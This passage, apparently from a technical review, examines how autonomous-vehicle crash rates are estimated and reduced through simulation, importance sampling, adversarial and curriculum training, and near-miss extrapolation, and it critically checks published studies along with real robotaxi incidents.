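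### A real car among virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware. It drove on a 4 km highway loop and an urban test track, both in Michigan and empty of other traffic. A simulator generated the surrounding cars and sent their positions to the test car by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The test car reacted to the simulated cars as if they were real, but could collide with them without damage.

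The estimates reached the 30% target after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 on the urban track. Natural traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. But the researchers had simplified the traffic model for these runs, since even 10,000 laps with the full model would have been too much work for a university group. The resulting crash rates therefore describe the car in simplified traffic and can't be compared with the rates for human drivers. The tests also bypassed much of the car's perception, because the software received the other cars' positions directly instead of detecting them.

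A confidence interval based on so few runs can also be unreliable. Even with equal weights, a test can reach 30% precision in 117 runs only if at least 24 of them, about a fifth, end in a crash. The usual formula assumes that the average of the weights follows a bell curve, which is doubtful with only 24 crashes and even more doubtful if their weights differ greatly.

### What "unbiased" covers

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that the altered traffic gives the same crash rate, on average, as their model of natural traffic. If real drivers brake hard twice as often as the model assumes, both will give the same wrong rate. More tests in the same simulator cannot show whether the model is realistic.

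The word "average" also needs attention. Suppose that the criticality measure overlooks one kind of dangerous state, perhaps because the vehicle has a fault that no human driver shares. The background cars then behave naturally in that state, so crashes from it stay as rare as in natural traffic, and each has a weight of about 1. Let these crashes make up 0.5 of the 1.58 in 10 million:

- In 91,000 tests, the chance of seeing even one of them is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the tester will typically report a rate near 1.08 in 10 million, about a third too low.
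- About once in 220 repetitions of the whole test, one such crash does occur. With a weight of 1, it adds 1/91,000 to the estimate, which is then about 70 times too high.

The estimate is exactly right when averaged over many repetitions of the test, but a developer runs the test once and will almost certainly get a figure that is too low. The confidence interval doesn't reveal the error, because it depends on the spread of the weights observed in that one run.

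The best evidence against such a gap is a direct comparison. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and about 3 million in altered traffic, and the weighted crash rates agreed. The mix of crash types, the speed differences at impact and the distances in near misses also agreed. This is an unusually thorough check, but at a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million, the natural tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the rate they give is uncertain by 27% either way at 90% confidence. The comparison would probably have exposed a sampler that missed half of all crashes, but not one that missed a tenth.

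Such a check also requires the developer to run the tests that importance sampling is supposed to replace. An easier precaution would be to run an adversarial search that can interfere only in states that the measure rates as uncritical. Any crash it found would show that the measure had missed a critical state, but finding no crashes would prove little.

### Splitting

Testers can also make crashes more frequent without changing any probabilities, by copying the runs that come closest to a crash. This method is called subset simulation, or *splitting* because of the copying. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) names it and importance sampling as two ways to estimate failure rates faster.

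In the chain, a tester might start 1,000 runs in the clear state. About 10 reach the close state. The tester copies each of these 100 times and continues the 1,000 copies with new random events. About 100 reach the imminent state, and the tester copies each of those ten times. About 500 of the new copies crash. Multiplying the three fractions gives an estimated crash probability of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 per run. The procedure uses 3,000 short runs, and the same number of ordinary simulation runs would produce one or two crashes.

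*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this to two self-driving cars that move into the same middle lane from opposite sides. One car can notice the other within a certain range, and turns back if the time to collision is 10 seconds or less. Six nested ellipses surround each car. The smallest just encloses the car, and the largest is twice that size. A run reaches the next level when the matching ellipses of the two cars touch, and contact between the smallest ellipses counts as a collision. At each level, the method copies the successful runs, or *particles*, until there are 100 again.

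With the longest detection range tested, the estimated collision probability was 5.4 in 10 million, while ordinary simulation found no collisions. Shortening the range by 9% raised the estimate about 350-fold. An engineer could use these estimates to decide how long the detection range needs to be. Ordinary simulation would have shown no difference among the three longest ranges.

The reported results for ordinary simulation include a collision rate of 79 in a million, however, which is impossible with the 100 repetitions of 100 runs described for splitting, because a single collision in 10,000 runs is a rate of 100 in a million. A million runs would fit. But at the setting where splitting gave 7.6 collisions in a million, ordinary simulation produced none, and if splitting's estimate were right, the chance of that in a million runs would be about 1 in 2,000. Splitting may have overestimated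 the risk there, unless the number of ordinary runs varied between settings.

Splitting avoids extreme weights, and the tester needs only to be able to simulate events, not to know their probabilities. But it requires a good measure of progress towards a crash. If a sensor fault makes a car swerve into a distant neighbour, the runs with the fault look harmless until the last moment, and the tester may discard them in favour of runs in which the cars merely drive close together. Copies of a run also share its history up to the split. In the chain, all 500 crashes came from the 10 runs that reached the close state, so they provide much less evidence than 500 independent crashes. The tester must also be able to restart the simulation from the middle of a run, if necessary by replaying random seeds as Lee and colleagues did.

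### A guarantee from a finite number of tests

Ordinary confidence intervals for weighted crashes are reliable only with enough data, and nobody can say in general how much is enough. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive a limit that holds for any number of tests. They first cap the weights by drawing a share α of the samples from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from the natural distribution. Because q is then at least (1 − α)p everywhere, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With half the samples from each source, the cap is 2.

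After N tests, the true failure probability is below

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

with confidence 1 − β. Z is the average weight, with runs that did not fail counting as zero, and V is the variance of these values. The better the sampler targets the failures, the smaller V becomes, and the faster the limit approaches the true rate.

Dietrich and colleagues tested this method on a car that has to brake behind another. They took a set of starting positions and speeds that is safe if the car can brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that can brake at only 3 m/s². Collisions occurred from 0.85% of the starting states, nearly all close to the edge of the set. The cut-in at 15 m, less than a metre inside the limit for full braking, would be a state of this kind. Over the range tested, running ten times as many tests brought the upper limit on the failure rate almost ten times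 closer to the true rate, while random sampling brought it about three times closer. For a simulated drone with a true failure rate of 1.37%, a million tests gave an upper limit of 1.38%, against 1.43% for random sampling.

These failure rates are tens of thousands of times higher than the one Feng and colleagues measured, and the guarantee requires far more tests when crashes are that rare. At 95% confidence and with a cap of 2, the last term of the formula is about 17/N, regardless of the test results. After 91,000 tests, the limit could not be lower than 1.9 in 10,000, about 1,200 times the crash rate that Feng and colleagues estimated from the same number of tests. Bringing the last term down to the estimated rate would take 109 million tests. By the rule of three, 19 million crash-free drives in natural traffic would bring the upper limit down to the same rate.

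A sharper formula might reduce these numbers but would not solve the underlying problem. The probabilities of all possible runs add up to 1, so a sampler that makes some runs more likely must make others less likely. If those others include an unknown kind of crash, the altered test is less likely to find it than the same number of natural drives. Reducing 190 million tests to 91,000 is therefore justified only if the tester has good reason to think the criticality measure covers nearly all the ways this particular vehicle can crash.

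## Training and redesigning the vehicle around critical states

When a search finds a way for the vehicle to crash, developers can retrain the policy, improve a sensor or tighten its specification, or narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude the conditions in which the crash happens. They first have to find the cause, because retraining is the wrong fix for some failures.

### Choosing the repair

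Suppose the ego vehicle overestimates the gap in a simulated cut-in and hits the other car. The developers can replay the event with the vehicle given the true gap. If it still crashes although a safe action existed, the policy needs retraining. If it now avoids the crash, the fix depends on the size of the original error. An error larger than the specification allows suggests a sensor problem. If the error was within the specification, either the policy has to learn to tolerate it or the specification has to be stricter.

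Some crashes happen even with perfect measurements and the best possible action. On a wet road where both cars can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of 18.8 m to avoid a collision if the driver who cut in makes an emergency stop. The actual gap is 15 m, so retraining or a better sensor would help only if it let the vehicle anticipate the cut-in. Limiting the vehicle's speed to 22 m/s in the rain would reduce the required gap to 7 m, but it would also narrow the ODD and slow the vehicle on every wet drive to protect against a rare event.

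### Starting training in a critical state

In ordinary training, a driving policy encounters a critical state only when one happens to arise in a simulated drive. If the policy makes a decision every 0.75 seconds and another car cuts in once every ten minutes, the policy makes 800 decisions per cut-in. If each training episode instead starts as the other car enters the lane and lasts four decisions, the same 800 decisions include 200 cut-ins.

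In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025) choose the starting states for training from recordings of an expert who completes the task. Every state begins with a weight of 1. After each episode, the program changes the weight of its starting state to (H − L)/H, where L is the number of steps the episode lasted and H is the maximum number of steps. With H = 500, a state from which the policy fails after 50 steps gets a weight of 0.9, and one from which it survives for 450 steps gets 0.1. The program picks states in proportion to their weights, so it picks a state less often once the policy can handle it.

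The method was tested in a maze rather than in traffic. A narrow passage between lava pits joined two open areas, and the policy received a reward or penalty only when it reached the goal or fell into the lava. Standard reinforcement learning did not learn to reach the goal in 300,000 steps. The new method did, and it matched or beat two other methods that had 15 times as much expert data. Learning was far slower when the starting states were picked evenly from the same recordings, so the benefit came from the emphasis on danger and not just from starting partway through the task.

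The ranking also has to change as the policy learns. Mehra and colleagues tried a fixed ranking, based on how often random actions fail within four steps. It sped up learning even more at first, but the policy later got worse at starting from unfamiliar places.

Starting states taken from the last moments of simulated crashes may include some where a collision is already unavoidable. Those states would keep a weight close to 1 however good the policy became. Expert recordings mostly avoid this problem because the expert got through every recorded state, so a way out existed.

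Extra training on critical states can make a real vehicle timid, because it has to guess what other drivers intend and learns from training how often they brake. An ideal policy in a Markov decision process (MDP) should not have this problem, since the best action in a state doesn't depend on how often training visits that state. In the earlier example, where 1 in 10 drivers who cut in brake straight afterwards, a reported slowdown meant a 47% probability of braking. If half the drivers brake in training, the policy will behave as if that probability were 89%. Without a reported slowdown, it will behave as if the probability were 18% instead of 2.4%. It will therefore often brake for drivers who don't intend to stop.

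### An attacker limited to a few moments

*Adversarial training* trains the driving policy against a second program designed to make it fail. In many versions, this attacker interferes at every step and receives as reward whatever the driving policy loses. Since the policy is usually rewarded for speed, the attacker can increase its own reward just by slowing the car down.

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) reward the attacker only for causing a collision and let it interfere in at most 5 of up to 30 steps. At each step, the attacker chooses whether to attack and selects a target acceleration for the car. An algorithm then searches for small changes to the 26 numbers the car's policy receives, such as the distances and speeds of neighbouring vehicles, that would produce this acceleration. In the cut-in, the attacker could wait until braking was essential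 and then make the gap look larger.

The driving policy earns reward for speed and loses reward for collisions. Few steps contain an attack, so the program stores those steps separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also penalises the policy if the attack's false observations change its choice of action too much.

The researchers simulated a left turn across traffic in which the car controlled only its acceleration. The table compares their policy with three others. The error size is the largest change the attacker may make to any observed number.

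| Training method | Collisions without attacks | Error size 0.03 | Error size 0.05 | Error size 0.07 | Average speed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 0% | 82% | 87% | 90% | 13.0 m/s |
| With a safety constraint (SAC_Lag) | 4% | 32% | 51% | 61% | 12.7 m/s |
| Under constant attack (DARRL) | 18% | 52% | 58% | 65% | 12.7 m/s |
| Attacks limited to a few moments | 0% | 4% | 4% | 39% | 11.0 m/s |

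The new policy drove 15% slower than the ordinary one even when nobody attacked it. Wei and colleagues consider this a reasonable tradeoff for caution. But a slower car has more time to recover from a false reading, so some of the improvement may come from the lower speed alone. Limiting the ordinary policy to 11 m/s would show how much. The researchers did not measure comfort, which can't be judged from average speed because a car can maintain its average and still brake harshly.

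Retraining and sensor specifications can work together. Retraining made the policy tolerate errors up to about 0.05, but collisions jumped between error sizes of 0.05 and 0.07, so a specification would have to keep the sensor's errors within about 0.05.

In experiments by Wei and colleagues, two policies trained under constant attack drove too aggressively and collided more often, even in ordinary traffic. The researchers attribute this to a lack of normal driving in the training data. The result contradicts their argument that attacks at every step enforce needless caution, which seems plausible because a car that can never trust its sensors is safest when it drives slowly. The slowest policy in their results table was the one trained with few attacks.

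The comparison also favours the new policy because the other three had not trained against this attacker. In the test closest to facing an unfamiliar attacker, which removed the limit of five attacks, the new policy had a collision rate 26.83% lower and a success rate 6.5% lower than a version trained under constant attack. If these are percentage points, like the paper's other comparisons, the share of runs in which the car neither crashed nor completed the turn was about 33 percentage points higher, so the new policy avoided collisions partly by not finishing the turn. The attacker still altered the observations in the same way, so the test provides little evidence about other faults, such as a sensor that misses a car entirely.

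### Scenarios that are hard but solvable

Unavoidable crashes are useless for training. Every action leads to the same loss, so the policy can't learn which is better.

*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to prevent this. It borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. On a simulated straight highway, three nearby cars earn reward for getting close to the ego vehicle and blocking it, but lose reward for hard impacts. These cars and the ego vehicle take turns training, so that the danger grows with the ego vehicle's skill.

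After more rounds of training, the attackers caused more collisions with a fixed ego vehicle. An ego vehicle with more training collided less often with the final attackers, but Yang and colleagues tested it only against attackers from the same training process. Penalising hard impacts also doesn't guarantee that the vehicle can avoid a collision, because even a gentle one can be unavoidable.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, test for a way out directly. They use 9-second traffic recordings collected by Waymo:

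1. For each recording, a program generates 32 plausible paths for a nearby car.
2. A rule-based driver that knows in advance where every car will go attempts each version. A path is solvable if this driver avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.
3. The researchers retrain the path generator to prefer solvable paths.
4. While the driving policy trains, another network predicts its chance of success in each scenario. The program then chooses scenarios in proportion to the predicted chance of failure.

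A scenario with a 20% chance of success comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. Without the solvability test, impossible scenarios would always have the highest priority. The network's predictions were correct 73% of the time. Of the 10% of cases with the highest predicted risk of failure, 88.5% failed.

Retraining the generator reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, out of about 15,360. The scenarios remained dangerous, as the average minimum time to collision stayed at 0.58 seconds. The researchers then trained driving policies on 382 recordings and tested them on 98 others.

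| Training scenarios | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| With unrestricted attacks | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| With solvable attacks | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| With solvable attacks, chosen by difficulty | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

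The full method needed about 564,000 training steps to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16%, while unrestricted attacks needed 950,000.

These results are good evidence that training on dangerous situations can improve ordinary driving, but weaker evidence that the solvability test itself helps. Only 4% of the original paths were unsolvable, and the resulting 1.2-point drop in crashes is smaller than the variation between training runs. Mei and colleagues argue that unsolvable attacks make a policy too cautious, but the policy trained with unrestricted attacks completed more of its route in ordinary traffic than the one trained on recordings alone. They don't report speed or comfort, so a change in driving style could have gone unnoticed.

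The definition of "solvable" is also generous. If the rule-based driver has advance information that a car cutting in is about to make an emergency stop, it can start braking before that car enters the lane. A real vehicle doesn't have this information, so the rule-based driver may solve scenarios that no real vehicle could.

Training on dangerous situations seems to help overall only if the training data also includes ordinary driving. Mei and colleagues kept the original recordings alongside the attacks, and half of each batch in the left-turn experiment came from steps without an attack. The policy trained under constant attack crashed in 18% of left turns without any interference, while the policy with ordinary training had no crashes under the same conditions. All these policies also drove poorly, and even the best one in the Waymo scenarios crashed in about one in eight 9-second drives.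 The same training may therefore help less in a vehicle that already drives well.

### Looking for likely failures while driving

A vehicle can also search for possible failures while driving and plan around them, without further training of its policy. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) describes such a planner for an intersection with one other car. Given the cars' current positions and speeds, a diffusion model generates sensor errors likely to cause a collision. The original model took 25 seconds to produce 1,000 samples, and the researchers trained a faster copy that took 0.28 seconds.

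At each step, the planner draws 200 sequences of sensor errors, simulates the outcome of each and keeps the 40 that come closest to a collision. It then picks the path that stays as far as possible from every position the other car reaches in those 40 simulations. Close to the intersection, where the model no longer works, the planner reuses the last set and chooses the most cautious acceleration required in any plausible case.

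In 130,000 simulated runs, the planner had 11 collisions and a standard driving model had 29, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The planner was late in 85.6% of runs and the standard model in 86.7%, so the extra safety did not cause more late arrivals. But because both were late so often, the rate of late arrivals is a poor measure of how much time the planner loses.

The baseline figure of 29 collisions in 130,000 runs is also puzzling. Wang and colleagues had run the standard model about 800 million times to collect examples of failures, and recorded 5,020 collisions. At that rate, 130,000 runs should have produced about one. Different starting conditions might explain the difference, but the paper describes the set-up as the same.

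Few of the generated errors cause a crash. When the other car comes from the east, 1.6% do, or about three of the 200 samples. Most of the 40 cases the planner avoids are therefore near misses, which may still be useful because they show where the other car could be. A more serious limitation is that the sampler learned only how the standard model fails. The new planner takes different paths and may fail in other ways. The other car also followed the same driver model in training and testing, so the result does not show that the planner would handle a more aggressive driver.

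### A separate controller for emergencies

In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) divide driving between two controllers instead of training one policy to balance speed and safety. A regular controller keeps the average running cost low, and an emergency controller tries to keep the system out of unsafe states. They argue that limiting average danger is not enough, because a car can keep a safe distance on average and still hit something.

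The emergency controller maximises the long-run probability of staying safe from one step to the next. If that probability is 0.999, the chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so even a small improvement per step matters. The emergency controller is also designed for the case in which the regular controller chooses the worst available action, so its protection doesn't depend on how well the regular controller performs.

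The emergency controller acts at every step, whereas a safety filter takes over near the edge of the safe set. The regular controller learns as if the system always stayed safe. This can make a risky shortcut look good, because runs that ended badly don't count, and the emergency controller then has to compensate. The mathematics also requires every action in a safe state to leave some chance of being safe at the next step. A car about to hit something violates this condition, so the designer has to remove such states from the safe set beforehand. Lin and colleagues tested the method on a grid world and on a simulated car driving to a goal, but not in traffic, where the safe set depends on what other drivers do.

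### Keeping some failures for the final test

A policy retrained on known failures may learn to avoid them without becoming safer. For example, a policy trained on the truck crashes that Warner and colleagues found could learn to brake at the pointless shift to the right that preceded the harmful shift to the left. It would then pass every replay of those crashes but still crash when a real sensor error went straight to the left.

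Developers have to set some failures aside for testing before they retrain the vehicle. A search often finds many versions of the same crash, so failures set aside at random would have near-copies in the training data. It is better to hold back whole groups, such as every failure with one error pattern or from one stretch of road. Mei and colleagues split their training and test scenarios by recording, so that no recording was used for both. A stricter test would also hold back one source of failures, for example by training against sensor errors and testing with aggressive drivers.

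Held-back failures lose their value if developers use them repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose developers test 20 versions of the software on the same 100 failures, and each version has an 80% chance of avoiding any given crash. If the results vary independently, the version with the best score will avoid about 87 crashes, although it is no safer than the others. Developers need one set of failures for comparing versions and another that they use only once, on the version they intend to release.

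Testing a repair on the old vehicle's failures can show that it works beyond the cases used in training, but not whether it has introduced new ways to crash. To find that out, the developers have to run a new search for failures on the repaired vehicle and then estimate its crash rate again.

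## Whether simulated near-failures carry over to the road

A crash rate from a simulator predicts the rate on the road only if simulated drivers behave like people, simulated sensors err as real ones do, and the simulated situations include those the vehicle will meet. In the importance-sampling example, 1 in 10,000 drivers who cut in made an emergency stop and half of these stops ended in a crash, giving 0.5 crashes per 10,000 cut-ins. If real drivers stop twice as often, and slower detection by the real sensors raises the share of stops that end in a crash to three quarters, the true rate is 1.5 per 10,000. A danger missing from the simulator adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on the road.

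### Simulated drivers

One check is to simulate traffic made up only of simulated drivers and compare their crashes with official records. Liu and colleagues did this in 2025 for a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Their drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to that in the city of Ann Arbor.

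The simulator's match with the crash records is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had tuned it to the same records. Standard driver models are designed to avoid crashes, so the researchers gave each driver a probability of overlooking a car, traffic light or sign for a while, then adjusted these probabilities to fit the crash statistics. Very different drivers can produce the same total. Drivers who overlook a danger 10 times per million miles and crash in 30% of those cases have three crashes, as do drivers who overlook one 30 times and crash in 10% of cases. But an automated vehicle that never compensates for other people's mistakes would crash 10 times with the first kind of driver and 30 times with the second. Autoware, the software under test, had a fault of this sort. When it had the right of way, it reacted to an aggressive driver only once that driver was in its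 path. A stronger check would be to tune the simulator on one city and test it on another.

Data are scarcest for the last seconds before a crash. When an obstacle suddenly appears, some drivers brake hard, some swerve and some freeze, and *Simulating the Unseen* argues that simple models may not capture this range. Even SHRP 2, a large US study of everyday driving, recorded only one to two thousand crashes, most of them minor, over millions of miles. Police records cover far more crashes but in little detail, and they miss 30–40% of those that cause minor injuries or none, so a simulator tuned to these records will miss those crashes too.

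Testers can avoid modelling drivers by replaying recorded events with new software in control of the ego vehicle. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, by Liu (2026), points out that data from the vehicle, the roadside and the traffic lights arrive at different rates, so the tester has to align them before each replay. At 25 m/s, an alignment error of a tenth of a second misplaces the ego vehicle by 2.5 m, a sixth of the gap in the cut-in. A replay stops being realistic once the new software acts differently from the old. If the ego vehicle brakes harder, a recorded truck behind it carries on as before and hits it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

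### Simulated sensors

Many simulators give the driving software the position of every object with a small random error, but real sensors can also lose an object altogether. In May 2025 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software because a vehicle that had stopped, or was moving at less than 0.5 m/s, could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025, published by the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA). In July 2026 Zoox recalled the software on 105 robotaxis because it might not detect heavy smoke at emergency scenes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). A search that only shifts objects' positions by a metre or two would find neither fault.

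To check a sensor model, a tester can drive a real vehicle past objects whose positions are known and compare its sensor errors with the simulated ones. The comparison should include the errors' average size, how long they last, and how often objects vanish. Liu and colleagues had much of the equipment for this on their track, with precise satellite positioning on the car and on a robotic platform that carried a dummy. They used it to test whether a real Tesla, relying on its own sensors, would pass cases generated by their method. In some cases a dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and in others a dummy child crossed outside a crosswalk. The Tesla drove at 20 mph and passed all ten cases. This is weak evidence, because a car that fails one case in five would pass all ten about 11% of the time.

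Liu and colleagues also ran Autoware in a real car among virtual traffic, but they bypassed the sensors. Autoware had crashes similar to those in the simulator. They don't report a crash rate from the track, so the simulated rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles can't be checked against one.

### Situations missing from the test

Before estimating that rate, Liu and colleagues gave Autoware a "driver licensing test" of 14 scenarios, which represent 71.5% of crashes in the kind of urban driving they studied. Autoware passed six. In the cut-in scenario, it failed 14 of 46 cases.

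The gap is larger than the missing 28.5%, because that figure is based only on how people crash, and automated vehicles also fail in other ways. In continuous simulated traffic, Autoware tried to steer around a car edging into a roundabout and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in particular positions. It also stopped at a green light for a car that faced a red one, because its predictions didn't account for traffic lights. A tester working from a list of human crash types would probably have missed both problems.

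Simulators can also include every danger separately and still misjudge how often dangers occur together. *Simulating the Unseen* criticises them for nearly always varying physical conditions independently. If the road is slippery 5% of the time and visibility is poor 5% of the time, a simulator that varies the two independently combines them 0.25% of the time. But rain causes both. If they coincide 4% of the time on real roads, the simulator makes the combination 16 times too rare, and driving more simulated miles won't correct this.

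### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Near misses recorded on real roads avoid some of these problems, because the drivers are real. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that estimates the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels, offers a way to turn them into a crash rate:

1. Record the lowest time to collision in each encounter.
2. Keep the encounters in which it fell below a threshold of u seconds, and call the shortfall y. A crash is a shortfall of u, because the time to collision has reached zero.
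3. Fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the shortfalls. It gives the probability of a shortfall greater than y as (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the spread and ξ the shape of the tail.
4. Set y = u to get R, the probability that a near miss turns into a crash. Multiply R by the number of near misses per year.

The answer is very sensitive to ξ. The table assumes a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a σ of 0.4 seconds and 1,000 near misses a year.

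| ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1 in 110 | 9 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 65,536 | 0.015 |
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

If ξ is negative, no shortfall can exceed σ/|ξ|. In the last row this limit is 1.33 seconds, so a crash is impossible under the fitted curve.

The method assumes that the near misses are independent and follow one distribution, that the observed hours are typical, and that the curve fitted to the near misses still holds for collisions. Testers usually try several thresholds and look for a range in which the fitted values stay stable. This checks the fit only among near misses, because there are no data between the closest near miss and a crash. *Simulating the Unseen* calls the assumptions about the tail strong and hard to verify. It considers near-miss measures reliable for ranking events by severity, but not for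 estimating absolute risk.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that researchers have applied the method to data from automated vehicles' sensors, including on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used Waymo's data and checked its predictions against extreme near misses, not crashes. The model predicted too many of the most severe events and too few of the milder ones, which casts doubt on extrapolating to crashes, since they are more severe still.

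### Five intersections in Leeds

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated human traffic at five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, England, for five separate hours each. The simulated drivers followed a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The researchers extrapolated from the near misses to a yearly number of crashes, then compared it with police records of crashes in 2021–2023.

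All five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the true crash rates when they fitted the curve to each hour separately and averaged the results, and three did when they pooled the five hours. But the police had recorded only one to eight crashes at each intersection, so the intervals were wide enough that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen within all five, though that number could be chosen only with hindsight. More encouragingly, both methods gave their highest prediction for the intersection with the most crashes, where they predicted 4.25 and 2.11 a year and the recorded rate was 2.67.

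Some of the agreement may be luck. The extrapolation was unstable. At one intersection, ξ ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five simulated hours, a wider range than in the table above. The researchers also scaled up from the weekday morning peak to all 8,760 hours of the year as if traffic were always that heavy, which should make the predictions too high. And their formula, as printed, leaves out the number of near misses, so twice as many equally severe ones would give the same prediction.

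The realism of the simulated drivers mattered, however. With a standard rule-based driver model at its default settings, the method gave invalid results at four intersections and a result of zero at the fifth. Earlier studies got useful predictions from that model only after fitting it to traffic at the intersections being studied. The learned model needed no such fitting, but its drivers hardly ever exceeded 10 m/s, so it could not simulate the highway cut-in.

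Liu, Prato and Markkula also tried counting the simulated crashes directly. Their yearly figures imply 28 crashes in the 25 simulated hours, 27 of them at one intersection, while recorded crash rates imply about 0.003 for the same period. The researchers attribute the excess to the training data, which contained many near misses but few if any crashes.

### When near misses and crashes have different causes

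The Leeds result supports an old objection to near-miss analysis. A driver who sees a hazard late and brakes hard produces a near miss, while a driver who never sees it is more likely to crash. If late braking causes 1,000 near misses a year, the curve might correctly predict one crash from them. But if drivers who never see the hazard cause two more crashes and hardly any near misses, the true total is three.

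One remedy is to sort near misses by type and extrapolate each type separately. Other researchers have done this for rear-end, lane-change and crossing crashes, but the Leeds crash records did not include crash type. Another remedy is to select near misses by crash probability instead of margin, as *Simulating the Unseen* does. Both help when several causes are mixed together, but not when a cause produces almost no near misses, such as a sensor that loses a pedestrian completely. Testers have to look for those faults directly, for example by deleting objects from the sensor data.

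A developer can reasonably use near misses in place of crashes to compare two versions of a vehicle if there is good reason to think that a near miss is equally likely to become a crash in both. Otherwise, the version with fewer near misses may crash more. An update might cut near misses from 1,000 to 500 but weaken emergency braking, so that 1 in 100 becomes a crash instead of 1 in 1,000. Crashes would then rise from one to five. Estimating an absolute crash rate is harder, and I would not rely on near misses for it without some real crashes to check against.

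### Crashes in ordinary conditions

Liu and colleagues justify testing basic skills by claiming that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They cite *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which does not give that figure. It reports that about 5% of the crashes happened at work zones or the sites of earlier incidents, and that 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. The claim presumably comes from subtracting both from 100%, which leaves about 93%.

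These definitions make "ordinary" a broad category that includes rain, which was falling in 11% of the crashes. Subtracting the corresponding 1.3% and 19.8% for human drivers leaves 79%, so most human crashes are also ordinary in this sense.

The sample also provides little evidence about self-driving software. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise. The other 1,099 involved vehicles able to drive themselves, but people were driving some of them at the time. When one of these vehicles rear-ended a human-driven car, a person was in control of it 72% of the time. Human-driven cars rear-ended these vehicles almost four times as often as the reverse.

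A location's share of crashes shows how dangerous it is only when compared with its share of miles driven. If work zones and incident sites account for 1% of miles and 5% of crashes, each mile there is about five times as dangerous as a mile elsewhere.

Still, a developer who tested only storms, roadworks and strange obstacles would miss situations that are ordinary by these definitions but can be critical, such as a cut-in on a dry road in sunshine. A search for critical states would cover these. The greater risk lies in moments that the criticality measure rates as safe. The licensing test leaves out cases that need little or no response, but a faulty vehicle could fail in those too, so any test programme should include some random, uneventful driving. Turns deserve particular attention. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 548 crashes of self-driving vehicles with human crashes at similar places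 and times, and the odds that the vehicle had been turning were twice as high in the self-driving crashes.

### Failures on the road

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car collided in Las Vegas. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would drive on, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped to let it pass. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another vehicle would do, made at speeds over 40 mph. The risk was greatest when a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped.

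A simulator search could plausibly have found this failure, which requires only one likely disturbance, a driver who stops instead of going. But no search would find it if the simulated drivers could only wait or go, and not creep forward and then stop. A search could also miss it by relying on time to collision, a measure that often fails when paths cross and might not register the creeping car. At 40 mph, the robotaxi needs 20 m to stop even when braking at 8 m/s², so a warning that comes only when the other car stops may be too late.

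On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who ran out between queued cars near her school, causing minor injuries. The weather was clear and the road dry, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The board has not yet determined the cause. Waymo says that its vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

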